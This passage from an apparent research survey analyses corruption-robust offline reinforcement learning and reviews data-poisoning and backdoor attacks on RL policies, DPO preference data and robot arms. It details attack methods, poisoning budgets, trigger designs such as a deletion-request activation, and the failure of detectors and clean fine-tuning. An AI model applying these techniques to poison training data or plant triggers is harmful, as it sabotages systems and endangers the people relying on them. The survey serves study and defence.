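If 200 of the new corridor's successes are forged, engineers who assume 0.1% corruption choose the wrong corridor and lose 0.2 deliveries per run. If the log is clean, engineers who assume 1% corruption lose the same amount. If they assume 30%, both estimates fall below zero and the algorithm clips them to zero, so the log no longer affects the choice.

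Setting ε too high does more harm in longer tasks, because the algorithm subtracts a bonus at every step and the reductions add up as it works backward from the end. The estimated values of states far from the goal can then fall to zero, even along a good route.

The bonus is also more cautious than this example requires. With it, the algorithm switches to the old corridor at an assumed ε of about 0.34%, or 34 forged runs. But 34 forgeries could raise the new corridor's success rate by only about 7 percentage points, and it would take 100, or 1% of the runs, to explain the whole 20-point difference. With an older bonus from online RL, Hε/ν in the tabular case, the algorithm switches at about 1.1%, much closer to that 1%.

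Zhang and colleagues avoid the older bonus because it can become far too large when state-action pairs share features and the log covers some directions poorly. In their simulation with three features, a million records and 1% corruption, the older bonus stayed close to the largest possible error when coverage was good but rose rapidly as one direction became rare. The square-root bonus was looser under good coverage but stayed bounded. They leave open whether a better bonus could replace √ε with ε under partial coverage.

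### Weighting records by uncertainty

Ye and colleagues reweight the records to get a corruption term that grows linearly. Their algorithm, corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration (CR-PEVI), keeps the backward pass and the pessimism but replaces the robust oracle with weighted least squares. It also works with nonlinear value functions if the chosen function class can represent the values that the backward pass produces.

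The adversary distorts rewards and next states during data collection, up to a total of ζ. With ordinary least squares, these distortions can add as much as 2ζ to the total squared error over the log. The algorithm must then allow for a margin of error that grows as √ζ, even if the distorted records have little bearing on most of the estimates.

CR-PEVI divides each record's squared error by

σ² = max(1, uncertainty/α),

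where α is a tuning parameter. A record's uncertainty is the most that two candidate value functions can disagree about it, relative to how much they disagree over the whole log. For a state-action pair with m records, and before any weighting, this is about 1/√m. A record that resembles few others has a high uncertainty and gets a low weight, because a distortion there would face little contrary evidence.

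The uncertainties depend on the weights, so the algorithm iterates. It starts with every σ² at 1, recomputes all of them each round, and stops when none has more than doubled in the last round. In the speed example with α = 0.1, the false record's σ² goes from 1 to 10, then 30, then 48, while the honest records stay at 1. The fitted proportion rises from 0.10 to 3.2, still well below the correct value of 10, because weighting reduces the influence of an unusual record without removing it.

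In the tabular case, every record of a state-action pair gets the same weight, so the weights change the pair's penalty but not its average. A short calculation (not from the paper) gives a penalty of about ζ/m for a rarely logged pair with m records, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is how far an adversary could shift the average by using its whole budget on that pair. With ζ = 20 and m = 100, the penalty is about 0.2, compared with √(ζ/m), or about 0.45, without weights. For common pairs, ordinary sampling error matters more.

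Ye and colleagues prove that, in linear problems with n trajectories and a log with uniform coverage, the corruption part of the loss is at most of order dζ/n. This matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove a version that requires coverage only of the best policy, but its coverage measure depends on the weights, and they need uniform coverage to replace that measure with a fixed number.

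The theorem also requires knowing ζ, which determines α. If ζ is unknown, the paper suggests setting α in proportion to 1/√n. Theory for the online setting suggests that, with this choice, corruption adds no more error than ordinary sampling does, up to constants, as long as ζ is at most about √n. For 10,000 runs of 20 steps, that limit is a total distortion of about 100, equivalent to fully corrupting 0.05% of the transitions.

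This bound looks better than R-LSVI's, but the results are not directly comparable. They use different reward scales, and Zhang and colleagues let the adversary replace whole records after collection, including states and actions. In Ye and colleagues' setting, the logged states and actions really occurred, but one false next state can change everything that follows in the run.

Ye, He and colleagues extend the weighting to a learner that knows the rewards and estimates only the transition probabilities. Their algorithm, CR-PMLE, fits a transition model by weighted maximum likelihood, giving less weight to a record when candidate models give very different probabilities for its next state. Under uniform coverage, the corruption term is larger than their lower bound by about a factor of H. The proof assumes that every candidate model's transition probabilities are within a fixed ratio of the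 true ones. This rules out models that assign zero probability to a possible transition, which can make the log loss infinite.

### When there are more features than records

Bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are useless if a log has more features than records. Tran and colleagues avoid this in the sparse problems they study, where only s of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which.

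Under uniform coverage, they run R-LSVI without a bonus, using an oracle designed for sparse problems. The corruption part of the loss is of order H³s√ε/ξ, with no separate factor of d. In this setting ξ can stay constant as d grows, because they limit the size of each feature instead of the length of the whole feature vector. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. They suspect that a better oracle would improve the bound.

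Partial coverage is harder because of the pessimism bonus. The estimated and true weights differ on at most 2s features, but those features are unknown, so the algorithm must compute the bonus at each state-action pair using the worst possible set of 2s features for that pair.

Suppose there are 20,000 features, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and s is 10. Any fixed set of 20 features has about 10 ones at a typical pair. But almost every pair has at least 20 ones somewhere among its 20,000 features, so the bonus is as large as if all 20 unknown features were ones. The actual error involves one fixed set, while the bonus allows for a different worst set at each pair. In an example of this kind, Tran and colleagues show that the excess in the squared size is at least about s/λ. The constant λ, which stabilizes the regression, typically shrinks as the log grows, so the excess can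 become very large. They show that the usual proof gives a useless bound, but not that the algorithm would choose bad policies in practice.

Value iteration needs a bonus at every pair because it chooses its policy after estimating the values. It then favors the actions whose values came out too high, so an overestimate anywhere could cause trouble. Actor-critic methods avoid this by fixing a policy before evaluating it. In Tran and colleagues' version, the two parts alternate:

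- The critic considers all value estimates that use at most s features and agree with the robust regression at each step to within a set tolerance. It picks the one that gives the current policy the lowest value at the start of a run.
- The actor makes the actions that this estimate favors more likely, then returns the new policy to the critic.

The critic has to be pessimistic only about one policy's value from the starting state. With the most accurate oracle, this gives the corruption term from the previous section, H³√(sκε), where κ measures coverage only for sparse combinations of features. That oracle's search is slow because there are about 3 × 10³⁶ ways to choose 10 features from 20,000. A polynomial-time oracle raises the term to order H³√(sκ) × ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, the ε factor increases from 0.10 to 0.32.

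Even with the faster oracle, the whole method isn't practical, because the critic must search only among estimates with at most s features, and Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time way to do this without further assumptions about the data. Dropping the limit brings back a factor of √d.

### Several agents and human preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that coverage has a similar effect when a log contains preferences instead of rewards. Each record contains two trajectories and each agent's preference between them, and the adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of the records. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy. The algorithm infers the rewards with trimmed maximum likelihood, makes optimistic and pessimistic value estimates, and picks the joint policy from which the agents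 appear to gain least by deviating.

Under uniform coverage, the bound on how much an agent can gain by deviating is almost proportional to ε. If the log covers only an equilibrium and one agent's possible departures from it, the bound scales with √ε. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so the paper also considers coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents can coordinate their actions and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore the coordination. An algorithm for these keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

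### Comparing the guarantees

The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that vanish as the log grows. The rates use different scales for rewards and features, so their dependence on ε or ζ is easier to compare than their overall size. In the last two rows, k is the number of agents.

| Method | What the adversary corrupts | Coverage | Must the user know the corruption level? | Corruption term | Computation |
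|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LSVI without a bonus | Any field in a fraction ε of transitions, after collection | Uniform, ξ | Only if the oracle needs it | H³ε/ξ | Depends on the oracle |
| R-LSVI with a bonus | Same | One policy, κ | Yes | H²d√(κε) | Depends on the oracle |
| CR-PEVI, linear case | Rewards and next states during collection, up to a total of ζ | Uniform | Yes, ζ | dζ/n | Weights have a simple formula |
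| Sparse R-LSVI | A fraction ε of trajectories | Uniform, ξ | Only if the oracle needs it | H³s√ε/ξ | Polynomial |
| Sparse actor-critic, accurate oracle | Same | One policy, κ | Yes | H³√(sκε) | Intractable in general |
| Sparse actor-critic, fast oracle | Same | One policy, κ | Yes | H³√(sκ) × ε^(1/4) | No polynomial method known for the critic |
| Multi-agent, Nash equilibrium | A fraction ε of preference records | Uniform, ξ | Yes | Hk/ξ times almost ε | Intractable in general |
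| Multi-agent, coarse correlated equilibrium | Same | An equilibrium and single-agent departures from it | Yes | Proportional to k√ε | Quasi-polynomial |

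## Poisoning attacks that lower or redirect a policy's performance

The bounds in the previous two sections concern the worst corruption an adversary could choose, so they don't show how much a particular attack harms the algorithms engineers use. Researchers have measured that harm by building attacks and testing them. Policies in these experiments lost between 4% of their return, with 10% of the records altered, and about 90%, with 1% altered. The loss depends heavily on which records the attacker picks and what the attacker knows about the learner.

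### One optimization problem inside another

The learner solves the inner problem, which is to find the best policy it can from whatever log it receives. The attacker solves the outer one:

minimize the size of the change from the clean log D to the poisoned log D′, subject to: training on D′ produces the target policy.

An attacker who only wants the policy to fail can instead fix the size of the change to the log and minimize the trained policy's return. In both cases, the training code runs correctly and only the log contains false data. These attacks are difficult because the attacker must predict the outcome of an entire training run to judge each candidate change.

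*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sets out this formulation for offline RL and solves it for learners simple enough to predict. One victim learner averages the logged rewards for each state-action pair, estimates transition probabilities by counting the next states, and computes the optimal policy for the resulting model. The attacker sees the log, knows the algorithm and changes only rewards. The logged transitions stay the same, so the attacker can use linear constraints to require that the target action have the highest Q-value in every state by a fixed margin. This turns the two-level problem into a single convex one, which standard software solves exactly.

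### Why false rewards are enough

Ma and colleagues prove that such an attack exists for every target policy, provided the log contains each state-action pair at least once. The proof starts with the Q-values the attacker wants the learner to compute, such as 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. With a discount factor γ, the Bellman equation then gives rewards of 1 − γ for target actions and −γ for the rest, which the attacker writes into the log.

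Their smallest example has two states, A and B. In each, the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other state. The log holds one record of each of the four state-action pairs, γ is 0.9, and the learner correctly decides to stay. The attacker wants it to keep moving, with the value of moving at least 1 higher than the value of staying. If the size of an attack is the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, the smallest successful attack swaps the rewards, so that moving gives 1 and staying gives 0. Moving then has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and staying has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. All four rewards change by 1, so the attack has a size of 2.

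An attacker who measures the change to the rewards differently can end up falsifying fewer records. Lowering both "stay" rewards from 1 to −1 also gives moving a lead of 1. The changes still add up to 4, but only two of the four records are false. Ma and colleagues note that minimizing the total change can produce sparse attacks like this.

The changes an attack needs can be small relative to the rewards in the log. In a vehicle simulation with 400 logged steps, the attack moved the vehicle's destination with changes about 0.6% as large as the rewards, by the same square-root measure. In two grid mazes, the changes were 12% and 3% as large as the rewards.

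They also bound the cost in general. For the total change in a log of T records, the bounds are

½(1 − γ)Δ × n_min and ½(1 + γ)Δ × T,

where n_min is the number of records of the rarest state-action pair, and Δ is the largest amount by which a target action's Q falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. The lower bound rises with n_min because the attacker has to outweigh the honest records of a pair to change its average. But the two bounds are far apart. With 2,000 records, 10 of them for the rarest pair, and γ = 0.99, they differ by a factor of about 40,000.

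*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) extends the feasibility result to learners that maximize average reward per step. According to *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the amount of corruption needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the attacker may have to alter the reward for every combination of actions.

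### Targets that rewards cannot reach

The proof uses negative rewards, which would stand out in a log where every reward lies between 0 and 1. When the learner keeps a separate average for each pair, the attacker can stay within that range by writing 1 for every target action and 0 for everything else. The target policy then earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal, but the attacker may have to falsify most of the log.

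This option requires too much falsification against a learner that is still collecting data, because once the attack works, the learner takes the target actions almost all the time and the attacker has to keep falsifying their rewards. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore let the attacker change rewards only for other actions, and they prove that the attacker then can't achieve some targets. Suppose the attacker wants the delivery robot to turn left at the junction, but the target policy also hands over the parcel whenever the robot is at the laboratory. The attacker can't change the reward for handing it over, so turning right still leads to a reward of 1 and turning left leads to none.

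Shared features also make attacks harder, because raising the reward of one action can raise the learner's estimate for a better one. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a convex program that determines, for linear Markov decision processes, whether an attacker can force a given target on an online learner with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In tests on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, attacks succeeded in at least 97% of the cases that the program classed as vulnerable and failed in at least 88% of those it classed as robust.

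These limits don't carry over directly to an attacker who edits a fixed log, because that attacker makes the changes only once, but shared structure is still an obstacle. In Ma and colleagues' vehicle example, the controller's action is always a linear function of the state, and the attacker can reach only targets that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

### How many preference labels an attacker must flip

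*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a minimum number of false records for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy, often a language model, on comparisons in which a person preferred one of two responses. Yang, Xu and Lai assume that the attacker can only reverse some of these preferences and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a normalizing constant.

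Reversing a label then adds the same vector to the gradient of the training loss, whatever the current policy is. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs reversals whose vectors together cancel the clean gradient g at the target policy. Each vector is at most 2β long, where β is a training parameter, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) reversals. If g has length 10 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 50 reversals.

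The gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so in a log ten times as large it is typically about ten times as long. The lower bound on the number of reversals is therefore roughly a fixed share of the log. The number actually needed can be much higher, because the available vectors may not point in the right direction. Yang, Xu and Lai note that deciding whether any set of reversals works is NP-hard in general.

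### Measured attacks on neural networks

When the victim trains a neural network, the attacker can only approximate the solution to the inner problem. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) assume only that the victim's algorithm finds nearly the best policy that the log supports. Their attacker trains good and bad policies on the log, then changes the rewards so that the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad.

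Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) attack coverage instead of rewards in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method finds short sequences of behavior that are rare in the log and slightly alters the recorded states and actions to make them resemble common sequences. In a log of driving mostly on straight roads, for example, the few turns could disappear.

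Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of distortion among the records. They rank records by temporal-difference (TD) error, the amount by which a record violates the Bellman equation under the learner's estimates, because records with larger errors affect the value network more. If the harm from a change is proportional to its size times the record's TD error, and the squared sizes have a fixed sum, the attacker does the most harm by making each change proportional to the TD error. For example, if four records have errors of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the squared sizes must sum to 12, equal changes of 1.73 have a total effect of 10.4, while changes of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have a total effect of 12. This allocation is optimal only for the simplified formula, which does not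 measure the policy's return.

The newest of these attacks targets a world model, a network that predicts the next state and lets an agent plan ahead. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) first search for a false model that stays close to the truth but leads to bad plans. They then alter logged next states so that fine-tuning moves the victim's model toward the false one.

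The table compares the main results, all from simulated tasks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions poorly represented in the logs, while BCQ, BEAR and TD3-BC keep the policy's actions close to logged ones. The results from Qiu and colleagues are for their most damaging setting, which they label with two numbers, apparently the share of records changed and the size of each change.

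| Attack | Share of records | Size of changes | What the attacker needs | Victims | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No fixed share; total change equal to inverting 30% of rewards at random | Up to twice the largest reward | The whole log, but not the algorithm | TD3-BC, IQL, CQL | 11% to 64%, 32% overall |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1% | Up to 5% of the state's or action's largest component | The log; a trained agent for the stronger version | CQL, BEAR, BCQ, behavior cloning | 83% on average, 90% for the stronger version |
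| Qiu and colleagues | 1% | 0.5 | The log, with value estimates and gradients | CQL, BCQ, BEAR, IQL | 82%, 83%, 85% and 33% |
| Hu and colleagues | 10% of 5,000 fine-tuning records | Near the model's usual prediction error | The victim's architecture, weights and loss, and a clean copy of the environment | TD-MPC2, a planning agent | 4% to 25% |

These budgets differ greatly. Xu and colleagues allow a total change equal to about 60% of all the reward in the log, which is enough to invert about 30% of it, since inverting a reward changes it by twice its size. Hu and colleagues alter only 500 records, but their victim had already trained on a million clean ones.

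Zhou and colleagues also limited how much of the log the attacker could access. An attacker with access to 1% of it still reduced the return of a CQL policy for a walking robot by 70%, compared with 86% for an attacker with full access.

That 86% loss is hard to reconcile with the loss of only 28% that Qiu and colleagues report for the same robot and algorithm, with apparently ten times as many altered records and changes of a similar nominal size. The two groups select records differently and may measure the size of changes differently, so both figures could be right. But Zhou and colleagues used a single random seed for each simulator, while Qiu and colleagues averaged over five. The claim that slightly altering 1% of records can destroy a policy therefore needs replication.

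### Choosing records well matters more than changing many

Comparisons within each study are more reliable, because the budget and the victim stay the same. The clearest comes from Qiu and colleagues, who attacked CQL on the walking robot in four ways:

| How the attacker uses the budget | Loss of return |
|---|---|
| Random noise on random records | 15% |
| Harmful changes to random records | 43% |
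| Harmful changes of equal size to records with high TD error | 75% |
| Harmful changes in proportion to TD error | 82% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing which records to change and in which direction. Tuning the size of each change adds little, and in one of the other CQL settings, changes of equal size did slightly more harm than tuned ones.

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the designed attack lowered the total score by 32% and random inversion lowered it by 15%. Most of the damage from random inversion came from a single log, from a hopping robot, where it did more harm than the designed attack. In the other five tests, the designed attack lowered the score by 25% and random inversion by 3.5%. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their attack lowered a simulated running dog's return by 25%, compared with 5% for random changes, but random changes did more harm in two of the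 twelve tasks. *CS-GBA* (2026) also concentrates on critical transitions, but its aim is to plant a backdoor.

Choosing influential records is a separate decision from concentrating the changes in few records. When Qiu and colleagues apparently spread the same total change over ten times as many records, the performance loss for CQL fell from 82% to 28%. But their method limits the sum of squared changes, and by that measure the concentrated attack had ten times the budget. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that the attack became slightly stronger when a lower cap on each change spread the same total over more records.

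Zhou and colleagues explain their choice of rare sequences with a bound. If a policy's probability of taking each action is up to C times that in the log, its probability of producing a given sequence of l actions can be up to C^l times as high, or 32 times for C = 2 and l = 5. The upper bound on the error in the value estimates grows by the same factor, but the actual error may be smaller. In their test, altering consecutive steps reduced the return by 85%, and altering separate steps within the same sequences reduced it by 83%. Finding the vulnerable parts of the log therefore seems to matter much more than altering unbroken sequences.

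### What simple checks would notice

A check for impossible values would miss the swapped rewards in the two-state example, since 0 and 1 are both normal there. It might catch the attack by Xu and colleagues, which can raise a reward well above the largest one in the clean log. They limit the size of each change but report no test against a detector. Qiu and colleagues say their attack can evade statistical defenses, but they report no such test either. Their most damaging setting also makes the largest individual changes.

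Zhou and colleagues ran an anomaly detector, GradCon. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, was 12.5% on poisoned data and 12.0% on clean data. GradCon scores above 87% on other kinds of data, so it may be unsuited to robot logs, and a better-suited detector might detect the poisoning.

Hu and colleagues ran the most careful tests. One detector compares each logged next state with a clean model's prediction and adds up the discrepancies along a run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 against an aggressive version of the attack on a pushing task, but only 0.51 against the stealthy version in the table. The stealthy version reduces the policy's return by less than the aggressive one does.

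Hu and colleagues also tried a defense that drops the 20% of records that fit a reference model worst. On a walking humanoid, the attack did more harm with this defense than without it. They suspect the defense removed clean records and kept poisoned ones. The earlier speed example shows how that can happen, since the clean records there had larger errors than the poisoned one.

Another simple check compares each logged next state with the state at the start of the following record. An attacker can pass it by changing both entries to match. Altering 5% of the records this way still lowered the humanoid's return from 868 to 784.

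### How the measurements compare with the theory

The measured losses from corrupting 1% of the log are unsurprising given the lower bound dHε, which allows severe damage from 0.5% when there are 200 state-action pairs. But they don't test the formula, because a neural network controlling a robot with continuous movements has no obvious value of d, and most of these attacks adjust records slightly instead of replacing them.

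We can't conclude much from the upper bounds either. In the earlier 20-step example, the guarantee for robust value iteration was informative only when fewer than one record in 80,000 was false, a far smaller fraction than any budget in the table. The attacked learners also used ordinary training methods, and a more robust algorithm might have avoided some of the measured losses.

A successful attack shows that its budget is enough for one learner and one log. If an attack does little damage, a better one might still do more with the same budget. When Hu and colleagues installed their false model directly, the humanoid's return fell to 307, compared with 775 when they poisoned the data instead. A better way to steer fine-tuning might close some of that gap.

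The measurements do match one prediction of the theory, that a fixed amount of distortion does less harm in a larger log. When Hu and colleagues added clean records to the fine-tuning data and kept the number of poisoned ones constant, the attack became weaker but still worked.

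## Backdoors: how few poisoned episodes are enough

Adding clean records weakens ordinary poison, but it may do little against a backdoor. Clean records normally don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the attacker supplies all the data about what to do when the trigger appears, however large the log is. In experiments, three poisoned episodes alongside 320 clean ones disabled a robot arm, and 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models trained on billions of words. It is still unclear whether so few would be enough in a much larger robot log.

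### Why honest data can't outvote a trigger

Suppose the delivery robot's camera can see the wall at the junction, and an attacker plans to put an orange sticker there. In the original log, 90 runs turn right and 10 turn left. Without the sticker as a trigger, the attacker would have to add 81 left turns to make left the most common action, and about ten times as many if the log were ten times as large. But no honest run shows the sticker, so a policy that stores a separate entry for every state has no honest data for the junction with the sticker. A single added run that turns left there makes the data for that state 100% contaminated, however many honest runs the log contains.

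The states beyond the fire door were vulnerable for the same reason, but the attacker had to wait for the robot to stray into them. A trigger lets the attacker put the robot in a similarly vulnerable state at a chosen moment. The entries for ordinary states stay the same, so the robot performs normally whenever the sticker is absent.

A neural network doesn't store a separate action for each situation, so it has to learn from poisoned examples that the trigger sticker overrides everything else in view. It may ignore the sticker if there are too few examples, while too many may change its behavior even when the sticker is absent. The number needed has to be found by experiment. Experiments also need a control in which an unpoisoned policy sees the sticker, because anything unfamiliar can confuse a policy even without an attack.

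### Backdoors in offline reinforcement learning

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first backdoor attack on offline RL logs in *BAFFLE*. They trained an agent on the log to earn as little reward as possible, then used it to find harmful actions. They replaced 10% of the transitions with ones that combined the trigger, a harmful action and a high reward, so that a learner would prefer that action whenever the trigger appeared.

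The experiments covered nine algorithms on three simulated robots and a simulated car, with 100 test episodes for each result. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents' returns were on average 3.4% lower than those of clean agents. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, their returns fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. The trigger had little effect on clean agents, so most of the loss came from the backdoor.

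However, 10% was the lowest rate in the main experiments, which went up to 40%, so they don't show whether a lower rate would also work. Even 10% is a lot of data, ranging from 10,000 transitions in the smallest log to 200,000 in the largest. One of the nine algorithms, an offline version of soft actor-critic, had a negative return on the half-cheetah task even without the trigger, so its result is weak evidence about whether a competent policy can resist the attack.

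Behavior cloning lost about 60% of its return, compared with 50% for CQL and 53% for IQL. Since cloning ignores rewards, the false actions alone were enough to plant the backdoor. On the three robots, 20 triggered steps in a row lowered returns by 54% to 65%, while 20 single steps spread over the episode lowered them by only 13% to 28%, probably because the robots had time to recover between isolated mistakes.

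*CS-GBA* (2026) halves the poisoning budget to 5% and uses it on the transitions with the largest TD errors. The table gives returns for CQL on the two-legged walker.

| Transitions poisoned | Return without the trigger | Trigger on every 10th step | Trigger on every 20th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, chosen by TD error | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 3,485 | 2,972 | 3,290 |
| 10%, chosen by TD error | 2,382 | 213 | 1,100 |

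The walker's log has about a million transitions, so the random selection contained about 50,000 poisoned records. The same trigger still lowered the return by only 15% in that test, so a large number of poisoned records doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor. The small drop also suggests that the trigger did little harm merely by being unusual.

Even the well-chosen 5% had little effect when the trigger appeared on every 20th step. Doubling the poisoned share to 10% strengthened the backdoor but reduced the policy's normal return by almost a third, a drop that an ordinary test would probably reveal. On the one-legged hopper, the same increase cut the normal return from 1,941 to 937.

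Small differences between these attacks may mean little. With CQL on the walker and a trigger on every tenth step, Gong and colleagues measured a return of 2,297 for their own attack, while *CS-GBA* reports 1,336 for its rerun of the same attack.

### Backdoors added after training

Some offline RL policies don't estimate values. A Decision Transformer, for example, predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from the return the user wants. This is closer to cloning, and *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the rewards hardly affected backdoors in such models.

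Their own attack used 0.3% of the trajectories. After a single triggered step, the model produced the attacker's chosen action 72% of the time and kept 91% of its normal return. Gong and colleagues' attack used 10% of the data, succeeded 37% of the time, and kept 79% of the return. These results are averages over three kinds of model and six tasks.

The two budgets are not comparable, because Dai and colleagues assume an attacker who modifies a finished model and runs the additional training. Someone who can only add records to a log has much less control. The 0.3% therefore measures how much data this modification needs, not how much poisoned data it would take to plant a backdoor during ordinary training.

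The difficulty of planting a backdoor also depends on the action it is meant to trigger. In preliminary tests on the walker, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when the target action set every motor command to its limit, compared with 11% when it set every command to zero. An attacker who wants a robot to make one precise movement may need more data than one who only wants it to fail.

### A deletion request that activates a backdoor

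Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, consider a contributor who can later ask for some of their data to be deleted, as privacy rules sometimes allow. The contributor supplies harmful episodes that contain the trigger, along with camouflage episodes that contain the same trigger but keep the normal actions. Both kinds of episodes have high rewards. While both are in the log, the camouflage mostly suppresses the backdoor. The contributor then asks the provider to delete the camouflage, and the provider retrains the policy on the remaining data.

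In the table below, a quarter to a third of the triggered episodes contain harmful actions before the deletion. Afterward all of them do, even though the attacker's share of the whole log has fallen. The loss is the drop in return when the trigger appears for up to ten steps in a row.

| Robot and learner | Harmful share of triggered episodes before deletion | Attacker's share of the log, before and after | Loss from the trigger, before and after |
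|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3-BC | 25% | 10%, then 2.7% | 5%, then 26% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 33% | 15%, then 5.6% | 19%, then 45% |
| Walker, BCQ | 30% | 10%, then 3.2% | −6%, then 33% |

This is unusually direct evidence that the share of bad data in the states the attacker chose matters more than its share of the whole log. Across all six combinations of robot and learner, the average loss from the trigger rose from about 10% to 34%. As a control, Wang and colleagues deleted an equal number of clean episodes instead, and that loss changed much less.

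Two of the results are weaker than they look. With BCQ on the walker, the return under the trigger fell only from 1,822 to 1,777. The loss from the trigger grew mainly because retraining raised the normal return from 1,716 to 2,654. With IQL on the hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26% before the deletion, so an inspector who happened to test the trigger would have noticed.

The attack also depends on a provider that lets contributors delete selected episodes and keep others. But the provider doesn't have to retrain the policy from scratch. In three tests with a faster, approximate method of removing data from a trained policy, the loss rose 69% to 91% as much as it did with full retraining.

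### Poisoned records with correct actions

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a cloned policy without falsifying any action. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, using a simulated car race with five possible actions. They added a small colored patch to some of the images in which the expert was accelerating. Checking the expert's actions would not reveal the attack, because they were still correct. But every patched image was paired with the action "accelerate", so the clone learned to associate the patch with accelerating.

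Adding a patch to 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to implant a backdoor. The trained policy accelerated on about 96% of images with the patch, compared with a baseline of 31%, while its normal reward barely changed (839 instead of 841). A less conspicuous patch of random noise produced acceleration 80% of the time at the same poisoning rate.

The normal reward collapsed only when nearly all the acceleration images carried the patch, probably because the clone then had almost no examples of accelerating without it.

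Even if an attacker can control the policy's actions, the same poisoned dataset can lead to almost no loss or to complete failure, depending on when they use the trigger. Kalra and colleagues let an attacker show the patch up to 100 times per race. When it appeared at random moments, the average reward over 100 races fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does little harm. When it appeared at moments when the policy was confident in a different action, the average fell to about −4,700. With the same timing, the noise patch did less damage, lowering the average from 858 to 577.

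### Physical robots

Bühler and Schutera tested a backdoor on a small robot arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. Its policy, smolVLA, is a vision-language-action model, which computes movements from camera images and a written instruction. The trigger was an unusual word in the instruction, and the poisoned episodes paired it with one fixed pose.

They trained three versions of the policy and ran each 30 times without the trigger word and 90 times with it, for 360 trials in total.

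| Poisoned episodes beside 320 clean ones | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 25 of 90 (27.8%) |
| 1 | About 50% | 6 of 90 (6.7%) |
| 3 | About 50% | 0 of 90 |

In the first row, the unusual word cut the success rate nearly in half without any poisoning, so the effect of one poisoned episode is better described as a drop from 27.8% to 6.7% than from 50%. This is still a large difference for 90 trials, but each row comes from a single trained policy, so some of it could be chance variation between training runs.

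The arm also failed differently with one poisoned episode than with three. With one, it still made plausible movements toward the brick but rarely completed the task. With three, or 0.9% of the data, it went to the pose from the poisoned episodes and stayed there. Three episodes were therefore enough to control the robot rather than only disrupt it. But standing still is a simple behavior, and Bühler and Schutera leave open whether a few episodes could make the arm carry out a different task.

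Larger machines also appear vulnerable. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on sorting screws by color and packing parts. They poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, so that the arm would drop the object it was lifting when an everyday item serving as the trigger was placed in the workspace.

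Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran the poisoned policy ten times without the trigger and ten times with it for each combination of arm and task. Across the four combinations, the policy completed the task in 37 of 40 runs without the trigger, and the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with it. Each set of ten runs had 8 to 10 successes. With only ten trials, 8 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The team also reports no results for an unpoisoned policy, though an unfamiliar object in the workspace seems unlikely to make an arm drop the right item so consistently.

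### Why more clean training often leaves a backdoor in place

Engineers often fine-tune a policy, which means training it further on their own data. Clean data contains no triggers, so it has no examples of the right action in a triggered state. Training on it can make the backdoor fade, but only indirectly, as the network's parameters change.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned agents on clean records for a tenth of the original training time, and returns under the trigger changed by between −0.9% and +8.1%. On the industrial arms, the attack still worked in three or four of five trials after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues, however, found fine-tuning the most effective of the defenses they tried. Their backdoor may be easier to undo because they added it in a short round of extra training on a finished model.

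Poisoned records are also hard to find. Gong and colleagues tried two detectors that look for unusual activity inside the trained network. The detectors' average F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 across the four tasks. A third method, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified only 2 of 36 poisoned agents.

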